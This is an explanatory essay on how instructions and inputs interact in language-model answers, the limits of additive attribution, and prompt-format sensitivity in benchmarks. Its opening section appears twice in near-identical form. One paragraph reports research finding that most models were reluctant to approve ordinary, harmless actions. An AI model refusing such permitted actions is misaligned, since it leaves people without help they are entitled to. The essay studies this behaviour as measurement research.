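# How instructions and inputs interact in language models, and what additive attribution misses

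## What does it mean for an instruction and an input to interact?

A large language model is a program that reads a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It produces an answer by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A typical prompt contains an instruction, which states the task, and an input, which is the question, text or case the instruction applies to. Both sit in a template, which consists of the labels (such as "Review:" and "Answer:"), line breaks, spacing and punctuation that stay the same from one input to the next.

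People who build or audit language-model systems often want to know how much each part of a prompt contributes to an answer. A developer may want to find the line that causes a mistake, and an auditor may want to know whether a decision rested on an applicant's record or on a stray phrase. The usual method gives each part a number, which is easy to interpret when the parts act separately, but the parts of a prompt mostly interact.

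Defining an interaction first requires choosing how to measure the answer, and researchers use several measures. The crudest is correctness, which scores each answer as right or wrong and gives the accuracy when averaged over many inputs. The probability p of a particular answer keeps more detail, since it can move from 0.6 to 0.9 while the answer stays the same. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). They equal 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.94 when p is 0.95 and −2.94 when p is 0.05, and they have no upper or lower limit. They are also directly related to the raw score, or logit, that the network computes for each token. If only two answers are allowed, the log-odds of one against the other are the difference between their logits.

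### The review table

Suppose a model reads a review and answers one of two questions about it. The cells give the probability that it answers "yes".

| | Positive review | Negative review | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this review positive?" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| "Is this review negative?" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The main effect of a part is the change in output from changing that part, averaged over all settings of the other parts. Switching from the first question to the second lowers P(yes) by 0.90 for the positive review and raises it by 0.90 for the negative one, so the main effect of the instruction is zero. The main effect of the review is also zero, by the same arithmetic down the columns. Yet the model's answer depends almost entirely on the question and the review together. Someone who knew both could guess the answer correctly 95% of the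 time, but knowing only one of them would be no better than guessing at random.

The averages miss the interaction, which is how much the effect of one part depends on another. For two parts with two settings each, the interaction is a difference of differences. Here it is 0.90 − (−0.90) = 1.80, and the largest possible value is 2. In log-odds, the two changes are +5.89 and −5.89, so the interaction is 11.78.

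Whether an instruction and an input interact depends on which output is measured. The correct answer has a probability of 0.95 in all four cells, so a table of accuracies would show no main effects and no interaction, even though both tables describe the same model behaviour.

Main effects of exactly zero are an extreme case, but some choices with small main effects do have a large influence in practice. In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) tested 1,536 combinations of model and prompt choices, using LLaMA models and versions of them trained to follow instructions. One choice was whether to apply calibration, which corrects the model's probabilities using prompts without content. On average, calibration lowered accuracy for all but the smallest model. But that average is a poor summary, because calibration had eight significant interactions with other choices, and the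 7-billion-parameter models reached their highest accuracies with calibration, under particular instructions and examples.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) report a close real counterpart to the review table in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. They kept each text fixed and changed only the opening line, which requested either the true sentiment or the opposite one. They compared the logits of "positive" and "negative" at the first position of the answer. The largest model they tested, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, gave the true label for 92.0% of film-review snippets under the ordinary instruction and 14.0% under the reversed one. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, gave the true label for 82.5% under the ordinary instruction and 83.3% under the reversed one.

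With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, these figures can be converted into the terms of the table. An accuracy of A means that the share of "positive" answers is 2A − 1 higher on positive reviews than on negative ones. For the large model, that gap is 0.84 under the ordinary instruction and −0.72 under the reversed one, an interaction of 1.56. For the small model, the gaps are 0.65 and 0.67, an interaction of about −0.02. An explanation that attributes the answer entirely to the review would therefore fit the small model almost perfectly, but only because that model doesn't follow the reversed instruction.

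### An instruction selects a mapping

The large model's pattern is typical of instruction following. An instruction usually selects a mapping from inputs to answers, so which answer it makes likelier depends on the input. Changing the instruction would have the same effect on every input only if the old and new mappings differed by the same amount everywhere, which is true of few pairs of tasks.

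There is some evidence that models work this way internally. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) recorded the activity of selected attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text, while a model read instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They summed the average activity into one vector per task and added it to the model's internal state while the model processed a query with no instruction. In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50%. They used the same vector for every query in a task, so it can't have worked by carrying one particular answer. They describe such representations as information that induces the correct mapping. Although the intervention only adds a vector inside the network, its effect on the output varies with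 the query.

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-2 models identical queries under different instructions. The models had to state either an adjective's comparative or its antonym, and either an animal's colour or whether it can fly. For three of the four instructions, nearly the same attention heads were active in the earliest layers, and the patterns diverged in later ones. They conclude that instruction representations act as "circuit selectors", meaning that the instruction determines which route the query takes through the network. The evidence for this mechanism comes from 1-billion-parameter models and very simple instructions, so it is only suggestive for larger systems.

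By contrast, a phrase that makes "yes" more likely whatever the input is could have an effect that adds to the effects of everything else. Models can be biased towards one answer word, though *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a bias towards "no" rather than "yes", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. Rewriting neutral English A/B questions as yes/no questions raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

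*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) models such a preference mathematically. Huang asked ten frontier models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. A model with a settled view answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, as in the review table. A model biased towards one word gives the same answer to both. The log-odds of endorsing the action are modelled as (θ + m)/s when "yes" is the endorsing word and (θ − m)/s when "no" is, where θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, m is the pull towards "yes" (negative if the pull is towards "no"), and s governs how sharply the answer flips near a tie. Stance and pull are separate terms in a sum, but the pull can still be large. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the part due to the answer word was −0.70, towards "no", on a scale from −1 to +1.

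Reversed questions allow the same separation in practical judgments. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) described physical situations, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asked both whether using the tool was wise and whether it was a mistake. Answering "no" to the second question meant "go ahead". Most models were reluctant to approve actions under the ordinary wording. Sixteen models also answered the reversed questions, and in four of them a preference for the word "No" accounted for nearly all of the reluctance. The other twelve stayed reluctant after the researchers removed the effect of that preference, so their reluctance was about the action itself.

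In the review table, a phrase of this kind would subtract the same amount, say 1, from the log-odds in all four cells. P(yes) would fall from 0.95 to about 0.87 in two cells and from 0.05 to about 0.02 in the other two. The interaction in log-odds would still be 11.78.

### What the additive model forbids

The additive model states the idea of separate contributions exactly:

output = constant + instruction effect + input effect

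In the additive model, each effect can be any size, but the effect of changing the instruction can't depend on the input. This is the same as requiring every difference of differences to be zero, so three cells of a two-by-two table determine the fourth. From the first three cells of the review table, the additive prediction for the negative question about the negative review is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.85, which isn't a valid probability. In log-odds the prediction is possible, but it gives a P(yes) of about 0.00015, where the true value is 0.95. Fitting the additive model to all four cells at once also works poorly, since the best fit is 0.50 everywhere.

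Experimenters sometimes compute interactions from a starting point instead of from averages. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) measures how much each constraint changes the result when added alone to a base prompt, sums those changes, and treats the gap between the sum and the actual result as the interaction. With three constraints, as in that work, this gap combines the interactions of pairs and of the full triple. Applied to the review table, starting from the positive question about the positive review, the method gives −0.90 for changing the question, −0.90 for changing the review and a remainder of 1.80. The interaction matches the earlier figure, but the instruction's effect depends on the starting point. It is −0.90 when the review is positive, +0.90 when the review is negative, and 0 on average. I don't see a reason to treat any one of these as the instruction's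 real share.

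## What does it mean for an instruction and an input to interact?

A large language model is a program that reads a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It produces an answer by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A typical prompt contains an instruction, which states the task, and an input, which is the question, text or case the instruction applies to. Both sit in a template of labels (such as "Review:" and "Answer:"), line breaks, spacing and punctuation that stays the same from one input to the next.

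People who build or audit systems based on language models often want to know how much each part of a prompt contributes to an answer. A developer may want to find the line in a long prompt that causes a mistake, and an auditor may want to know whether a decision rested on an applicant's record or on a stray phrase. The usual method gives each part a number. These numbers are easy to interpret when the parts act separately, but the parts of a prompt mostly interact.

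We first need to choose how to measure the answer, which researchers do in several ways. The crudest measure is correctness, which records whether each answer is right or wrong and gives the accuracy when averaged over many inputs. The probability p of a particular answer keeps more detail, since it can move from 0.6 to 0.9 while the answer stays the same. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p). They equal 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.94 when p is 0.95 and −2.94 when p is 0.05, and they have no upper or lower limit. They are also closely related to what the network computes, which is a raw score, called a logit, for each token. If only two answers are considered, the log-odds of one against the other are the difference between their logits.

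### The review table

Suppose a model reads a review and answers one of two questions about it. The cells give the probability that it answers "yes".

| | Positive review | Negative review | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this review positive?" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| "Is this review negative?" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The main effect of a part is the change in output from changing that part, averaged over all settings of the other parts. Switching from the first question to the second lowers P(yes) by 0.90 for the positive review and raises it by 0.90 for the negative one, so the main effect of the instruction is zero. The same calculation on the columns gives a main effect of zero for the review. Yet the answer depends almost entirely on these two parts. Someone who knew only the question or only the review could guess the model's answer no better than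 chance, but someone who knew both would be right 95% of the time.

The averages miss the interaction, which is the amount by which the effect of one part depends on another. For two parts with two settings each, it is a difference of differences, here 0.90 − (−0.90) = 1.80 out of a maximum of 2. In log-odds, the two changes are −5.89 and +5.89, and the interaction is 11.78.

Whether an instruction and an input interact depends on which output is measured, so a claim that they interact is always a claim about a particular output. Here the correct answer has a probability of 0.95 in all four cells, so a table of accuracies for the same model behaviour would show no main effects and no interaction.

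Main effects of exactly zero are an extreme case, but in practice averages can still hide a large influence. In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) tested LLaMA models, and versions of them trained to follow instructions, on 1,536 combinations of model and prompt choices. One choice was whether to use calibration, which corrects the model's probabilities using prompts without content. On average, calibration lowered accuracy for all but the smallest model. But it had eight significant interactions with other choices, and the 7-billion-parameter models reached their highest accuracies with calibration, under particular instructions and examples.

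*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) provides a close real counterpart to the review table. The researchers kept each text fixed and changed only the opening line, which requested either the true sentiment or its opposite. They compared the logits of "positive" and "negative" at the first position of the answer. On snippets of film reviews, the largest model they tested, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, gave the true label for 92.0% of the texts under the ordinary instruction and 14.0% under the reversed one. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, gave the true label for 82.5% under the ordinary instruction and 83.3% under the reversed one.

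With equal numbers of positive and negative snippets, these figures convert into the terms of the table. An accuracy of A means that the share of "positive" answers is 2A − 1 higher on positive reviews than on negative ones. For the large model, that gap is 0.84 under the ordinary instruction and −0.72 under the reversed one, an interaction of 1.56. For the small model, the gaps are 0.65 and 0.67, an interaction of about −0.02. An explanation that credits everything to the review would therefore fit the small model almost perfectly, because the small model doesn't follow the reversed instruction.

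### An instruction selects a mapping

The large model's pattern is typical of instruction following. An instruction usually selects a mapping from inputs to answers rather than favouring one answer, so which answer becomes likelier depends on the input. The instruction's effect could be the same for every input only if the old and new mappings differed by the same amount everywhere, which is true of few pairs of tasks.

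There is some evidence that models work this way internally. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) recorded the activity of selected attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, while a model processed instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They summed the average activity into one vector per task and added it to the model's internal state while the model processed a query with no instruction. In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50%. The same vector served every query of a task, so it can't have worked by supplying one particular answer. Davidson and colleagues describe such representations as information that induces the correct mapping. The vector is simply added to the internal state, but its effect on the output varies with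 the query.

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-2 models identical queries under different instructions. The models had to state either an adjective's comparative or its antonym, and either an animal's colour or whether it can fly. For three of the four instructions, nearly the same attention heads were active in the earliest layers, and the patterns diverged in later ones. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction representations act as "circuit selectors", which determine the query's route through the network. The evidence comes from 1-billion-parameter models and very simple instructions, so it is only suggestive for larger systems.

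If a phrase only makes "yes" more likely, whatever the input is, its effect could simply add to the effects of everything else. Models do sometimes prefer one answer word. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a lean towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. Rewriting neutral English A/B questions as yes/no questions raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

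*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) models such a preference mathematically. Huang asked ten frontier models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. A model with a settled view answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, as in the review table. A model with a strong pull towards one word gives the same answer to both. In Huang's equation, the log-odds of endorsing the action are (θ + m)/s when "yes" is the endorsing word and (θ − m)/s when "no" is. θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, m is the pull towards "yes" (negative if the pull is towards "no"), and s controls how sharply the answer flips near a tie. The equation treats stance and pull as separate terms in a sum. The pull can still be large. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the part due to the answer word was −0.70 on a scale from −1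 to +1, towards "no".

Reversed questions allow the same separation in practical judgments. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) described physical situations, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asked models whether using the tool was wise. They also asked whether using it was a mistake, so that "no" meant approval. Most models were reluctant to approve actions under the ordinary wording. Sixteen models also answered the reversed questions. For four of them, a preference for the word "No" accounted for nearly all of the reluctance. The other twelve stayed reluctant after the researchers removed the word preference, so their reluctance concerned the action.

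In the review table, a phrase of this kind would subtract, say, 1 from the log-odds in all four cells. P(yes) would fall from 0.95 to about 0.87 in two cells and from 0.05 to about 0.02 in the other two. The interaction in log-odds would still be 11.78.

### What the additive model forbids

The additive model states the idea of separate contributions exactly:

output = constant + instruction effect + input effect

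In the additive model, each effect can have any size, but the effect of changing the instruction can't depend on the input, so every difference of differences is zero. Three cells of a two-by-two table therefore determine the fourth. From the first three cells of the review table, the additive prediction for the negative question about the negative review is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.85, which isn't a valid probability. Adding in log-odds gives a valid P(yes) of about 0.00015, but the true value is 0.95. Fitting the additive model to all four cells at once doesn't help, since the best fit is 0.50 in every cell.

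Experimenters sometimes compute interactions from a starting point instead of from averages. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) takes a base prompt, measures the change from adding each constraint alone, sums those changes, and treats the gap between the sum and the actual result as the interaction. With three constraints, as in that work, the gap combines the interactions of pairs and of the full triple. In the review table, if we start from the positive question about the positive review, this method gives −0.90 for changing the question, −0.90 for changing the review and a remainder of 1.80. The remainder matches the interaction computed earlier, but the instruction's effect depends on the starting point. It is −0.90 when the review is positive, +0.90 when the review is negative, and 0 on average, and the table gives no reason to treat any one of these as the instruction's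 real share.

Attribution methods must still assign shares, because their purpose is to divide one output among the parts of what the model read. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) defines additive attribution as a constant plus one number for each part present, which together approximate the output. *The Explanation Game* (2019) requires the numbers to sum exactly to the difference between the output and a reference output. The best-known choice is the Shapley value, which is a part's contribution averaged over all orders of adding the parts. Every such method needs a baseline, meaning a way to treat a part as absent, such as deleting it, masking it or replacing it with neutral text. The choice of baseline changes what the numbers mean. For financial documents, *Shapley in Context* (2026) uses an empty text to measure what a passage contributes, and data from an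 earlier date to measure the effect of what has changed since.

### Interactions that a task requires, and others

Whether an interaction is desirable depends on the task. One way to check is to compare the table of the model's answers with the table of correct answers. For the two review questions, the correct answers (yes, no; no, yes) already contain the interaction, so it is a required interaction that any competent model must show. If a change to the prompt doesn't change any correct answer, the table of correct answers has two identical rows, and an interaction in the model's table is unwanted.

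Removing the colon after "Answer" might leave the probability of the correct answer at 0.90 for one question but lower it from 0.60 to 0.30 for another. The main effect of the removal would then be −0.15 and the interaction −0.30, though nothing about either question would justify the difference. Any explanation of why punctuation might affect questions so differently is partly guesswork. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that, in prompts made of worked examples, vectors that carry the task tend to be effective only when they come from the key colon tokens. If a model gathers information about the task at the colon, altering it could affect the answers to some questions more than others. But that finding is about where the information is located, and doesn't test the effect of removing colons.

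Wording can also have an unwanted effect without interacting with the input. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared logically related forms of instructions that demand an exact count. Compliance was 20.5 percentage points lower with one form that used "avoid" than with the plain affirmative form. In a follow-up with nine models, moving the target later in an affirmative instruction lowered compliance by 18.2 points. These figures are averages, so they measure main effects of wording and don't show whether compliance falls equally for all inputs.

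Required interactions can also be incomplete. According to *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), models comparing two entities tend to be less accurate when asked which is smaller than when asked which is larger. The gap shrinks with model size and is negligible for Qwen3-32B. Both questions can be answered by knowing which entity is larger, so the weakness lies in switching how that knowledge maps to an answer.

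Weber and colleagues drew a related line between factors that should change a model's response and factors that should not. They sorted whole factors. Sorting interactions is finer, because a single line of the prompt can take part both in interactions that should affect the response and in interactions that should not. Farajidizaji and Raina's 9-billion-parameter model is an example. On the film reviews, three wordings of the ordinary instruction gave almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points. Under three wordings of the reversed instruction, the share of true labels averaged 48.7%, with a standard deviation of 31.1 points. The average alone looks like random answering, but the spread shows that the model followed some wordings of the reversal far better than others. The task requires the model to reverse the labels, but it doesn't require its success to depend on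 how the instruction is worded.

Calling an interaction unwanted assumes that the change in wording didn't change the task, and people can disagree about whether it did. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave models the same pair of sentences under prompts that stressed support, contradiction or missing information. Every prompt asked for one of the same three labels, so the correct label never changed. By the check above, any shift in the model's label is therefore unwanted. Kim and colleagues instead treat such shifts as a form of control that can be meaningful even without a gain in accuracy, and a user who wrote "look hard for contradictions" might well agree.

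## How much do formatting and wording change what a model does?

Researchers usually measure prompt sensitivity by wording or formatting one task in several ways, running the same test set with each version and comparing the accuracies. The gap between the best and worst versions shows how much a poor choice of prompt could lower accuracy. It doesn't measure interaction between the prompt and the question, because a change that makes the model slightly less reliable on every question can lower accuracy by the same amount as one that makes it fail on a few. Published gaps range from less than half a point to 88 points, and much of that variation is due to the researchers' choice of models, prompt changes and scoring rules.

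### Formatting alone: FormatSpread

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the formatting of prompts and kept the wording fixed. Their tool, FormatSpread, starts from a small grammar that describes a format as a series of fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Other strings join the fields, and lists of options also have a numbering style and a wrapper, such as (A) or [A].

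Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, so "Passage:" can become "PASSAGE -" but not "Text:". Extra rules exclude layouts nobody would write, such as a line break inside each field but none between fields. If a format relabels the answer options, the instruction changes to match.

The spread for a task is the accuracy of the best format minus the accuracy of the worst. Running hundreds of formats on a full dataset takes a lot of compute, so FormatSpread treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. It tests formats on small batches of questions, updates a probability distribution over each format's accuracy, and tests the formats that look most extreme more often. It uses half of its evaluations to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, its estimate came within 1 accuracy point of the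 true spread, compared with within 4 points when the evaluations were divided equally among the formats.

Sclar and colleagues compared prompt formats on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt contained one or five worked examples, which stayed the same for every format. With only ten random formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points across models. For LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats.

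Two models went through the larger search over 320 formats, with these results:

- LLaMA-2-70B, with one worked example, had a median spread of 0.171 (17.1 points) and a maximum of 87.6 points.
- GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 0.064 (6.4 points) and a maximum of 56.2 points.

The two medians come from different scoring rules, so they don't establish that GPT-3.5 was the more robust model. For LLaMA-2-70B, an answer counted as correct if the model gave the right option a higher probability than the other valid options. The researchers couldn't get full probabilities from GPT-3.5, so they checked whether its output began with the expected answer.

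Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" in a prompt raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% on a task that sorts passages into four kinds of stereotype, but most formatting edits had much smaller effects. When Sclar and colleagues sampled single changes across 53 tasks, 11% of the changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points when answers were chosen by ranking the options' probabilities, and 24% did so when the output had to begin with the expected answer.

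Formatting choices also seem to interact with each other. In an analysis of 500 formats per task on LLaMA-2-7B, the choice between upper and lower case barely predicted accuracy, with even a weak difference in only 3% of tasks. Yet in one format, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%. The effect of casing may depend on the rest of the format and mostly cancel out in the average. Sequences of edits were also unpredictable. When the researchers made two single changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as expected if the three accuracies came in random order.

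This makes comparisons between models fragile. If either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points under another format.

He et al. (2024) tested larger differences in layout by putting the same content into plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML templates. GPT-3.5-turbo's performance on a code-translation task varied by up to 40% depending on the template, while GPT-4 was more robust. Wording also produced large gaps in models of the same period. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45.48-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9.38% with the worst prompt.

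### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models with a wider set of changes. They used fifteen types of perturbation in four groups:

- Word-level changes add typos, delete common words such as "of", merge or split words, or insert extra spaces.
- Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
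- Paraphrasing rewords the question by changing its vocabulary, its syntax or both freely.

Some of these perturbations are harsher than their names suggest. By default, each word has a 50% chance of receiving typos, and the perturbation that inserts runs of spaces has a 10% chance of inserting up to ten spaces after each character. Padding adds five characters at each end.

Romanou and colleagues count a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. They checked this most closely for the four changes most likely to change the meaning: typos, deleted words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 2,400 samples and found five failures, which came from edits such as splitting the phrase "greater than". Three human experts labelled a smaller set, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases. GPT-4o wrote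 the paraphrases, and about 98% of the human ratings of them were 4 or 5 out of 5.

This is a reasonable check that a question is still answerable, but the question may be harder to read. A person would also slow down if half the words were misspelled. So I would treat the word-level results as measuring tolerance for damaged text, and the padding and paraphrase results as closer to measuring prompt sensitivity in the strict sense.

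The main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. The other two benchmarks are HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table below gives accuracy on the unchanged prompts and the accuracy lost under the most harmful change in each group. All figures are averages over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

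| Model | Unchanged (%) | Word-level (points lost) | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
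| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figure, an average drop of up to about 21%, matches the padding result for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the text cut its accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. This result comes from applying the most harmful group of changes to the weakest model, so it provides little information about the other seven.

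Of the changes tested, random extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy the most. Paraphrasing barely affected it, and padding with spaces raised it by 1.5 points. Padding did GPT-5 little harm, but each type of paraphrase lowered its accuracy by between 4.6 and 5.7 points. GPT-5 also scored below Qwen3-4B on the unchanged prompts, which suggests that minimal reasoning, or something else in the set-up, held it back. Its results here shouldn't be assumed to hold for GPT-5 with normal reasoning.

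On the two tasks that require longer outputs, the researchers tested Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Word-level changes to the prompt cut HumanEval scores from 37.2% to 0.9% for Qwen3-32B and from 47.6% to 1.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. The models copied the altered words into their code, writing "numbe r" where the prompt had split the word, and the code no longer ran. On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while augmentation raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.8% to 65.6%.

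#### Rankings and variance

Adding a single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases (Claude and GPT-5 weren't included). That figure includes every swap, even between two models with nearly equal scores, so rank correlations are more informative. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same. For prompts without worked examples, the correlations ranged from 0.91 for spaces around punctuation to 0.63 for padding with line breaks.

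Romanou and colleagues also asked how much of the variation in results comes from prompts. They recorded whether a model answered each item correctly under each version of the prompt, and split the variance of these results into two variance components:

total variance = item component + prompt component

The item component is the variance in average correctness between items, so it is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The prompt component is the variance in correctness between versions of the same item, averaged over items. An item adds nothing to it if the model gets every version right or every version wrong, and adds the most if the model gets half the versions right.

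The prompt component made up roughly half the total variance for most open-weight models and more than about a quarter for the commercial ones. For example, a model with 80% accuracy has a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its prompt component would be half of that, 0.08, if it always answered 64% of items correctly, always failed 4%, and got the other 32% right under half the prompt versions.

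The prompt's share of the variance isn't a fixed property of a model, since a harsher set of perturbations would raise it. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so the share includes any randomness in the output, and they describe it as an upper bound for that reason. It also doesn't estimate interaction, because it combines changes that affect all items equally with changes that affect only some.

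#### Combined changes and chain of thought

In a case study of Qwen3-8B on MMLU, Romanou and colleagues applied perturbations in pairs. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single perturbation did, and the second perturbation rarely restored the accuracy lost to the first. The same two perturbations could lower accuracy by quite different amounts depending on their order, perhaps because the second acts on text that the first has altered.

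They also tested whether chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering, helps Claude Opus 4.5 handle typos, deleted words and extra spaces. These changes lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21% without chain of thought, and from 93.02% to 90.64% with it. The drop was therefore 0.41 points smaller with chain of thought, a reduction of about 15% (the paper reports 17%). A GPT-5 judge rated the reasoning slightly worse when the input was perturbed, which may explain why the benefit was so small.

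### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

Scoring software can fail to recognise a model's correct answer. If a new template makes this happen more often, measured accuracy falls even though the model answers just as well as before. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such scoring errors account for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier work.

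The researchers tested seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each benchmark had twelve templates, which varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format. The researchers scored the models in two ways.

Conventional scoring compared the probabilities the model gave to the options in multiple-choice questions, and applied fixed rules to open questions. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, the rule was word overlap, so "Fifty years" earned only half marks when the reference answer was "50 years". The alternative used an LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether the model's output matched the reference answer, given the question.

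On the ARC-Challenge science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. Rankings were also more stable under the judge. The table below gives the average rank correlation between templates under each scoring method, using the same models for both. The last column comes from human graders, who marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates.

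| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

The MATH row also supports the argument, because its conventional scoring already recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and rankings were as stable with that scoring as with the judge.

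I think Hua and colleagues are right about average accuracy, at least for these models and templates, but their case is weaker for rankings on hard questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation for the four open-weight models rises only to 0.50. The paper's higher figure of 0.90 includes three commercial models, which the conventional method couldn't score.

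The last column is also less reassuring than Hua and colleagues suggest when they take it as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. Across all six benchmarks, 27% of questions changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, under at least one template. On GPQA Diamond, almost half did. (For MATH, the worked examples changed along with the template, so the template may not be responsible for every change.) Average accuracy can still stay almost constant, because the questions gained under a template make up for those lost.

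### Which results does the objection reach?

Scoring methods may also have inflated the FormatSpread figures. GPT-3.5's median spread of 6.4 points was measured by checking whether the output began with the expected answer, so a correct answer with a few words in front of it would be marked wrong. The LLaMA-2 figures come from option probabilities, which avoid that problem, but Hua and colleagues consider this method unreliable too. When they tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, switching to an LLM judge cut the standard deviation across prompts from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised mean accuracy from 37% to 56%. They didn't rescore the FormatSpread tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the 76-point spread would remain.

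Brittlebench let models reason freely but required them to put their final letter inside an answer tag, and the scoring software read only the tag. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% when the prompt included worked examples and used quotation marks as padding. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the software probably failed to find an answer in many outputs. This also casts some doubt on the 21.6-point headline figure, because it involves the same model and padding.

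The results for Claude Opus 4.5 are more reliable. In the chain-of-thought analysis, Romanou and colleagues excluded every question for which they couldn't extract an answer, and accuracy without chain of thought still fell by 2.79 points. The HumanEval collapse isn't a scoring artefact either, because code containing "numbe r" doesn't run.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) supports the objection with a larger experiment, which collected 140,000 outputs from four instruction-tuned models across seven tasks and five families of prompt wrapper. The choice of wrapper affected accuracy largely by changing whether software could parse the answer.

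Still, calling these failures artefacts makes sense only if the goal is to measure what a model knows. Many applications pass a model's output straight to other software. If a change of template makes the output unreadable to that software, the application fails, even if a judge would mark the answer correct.

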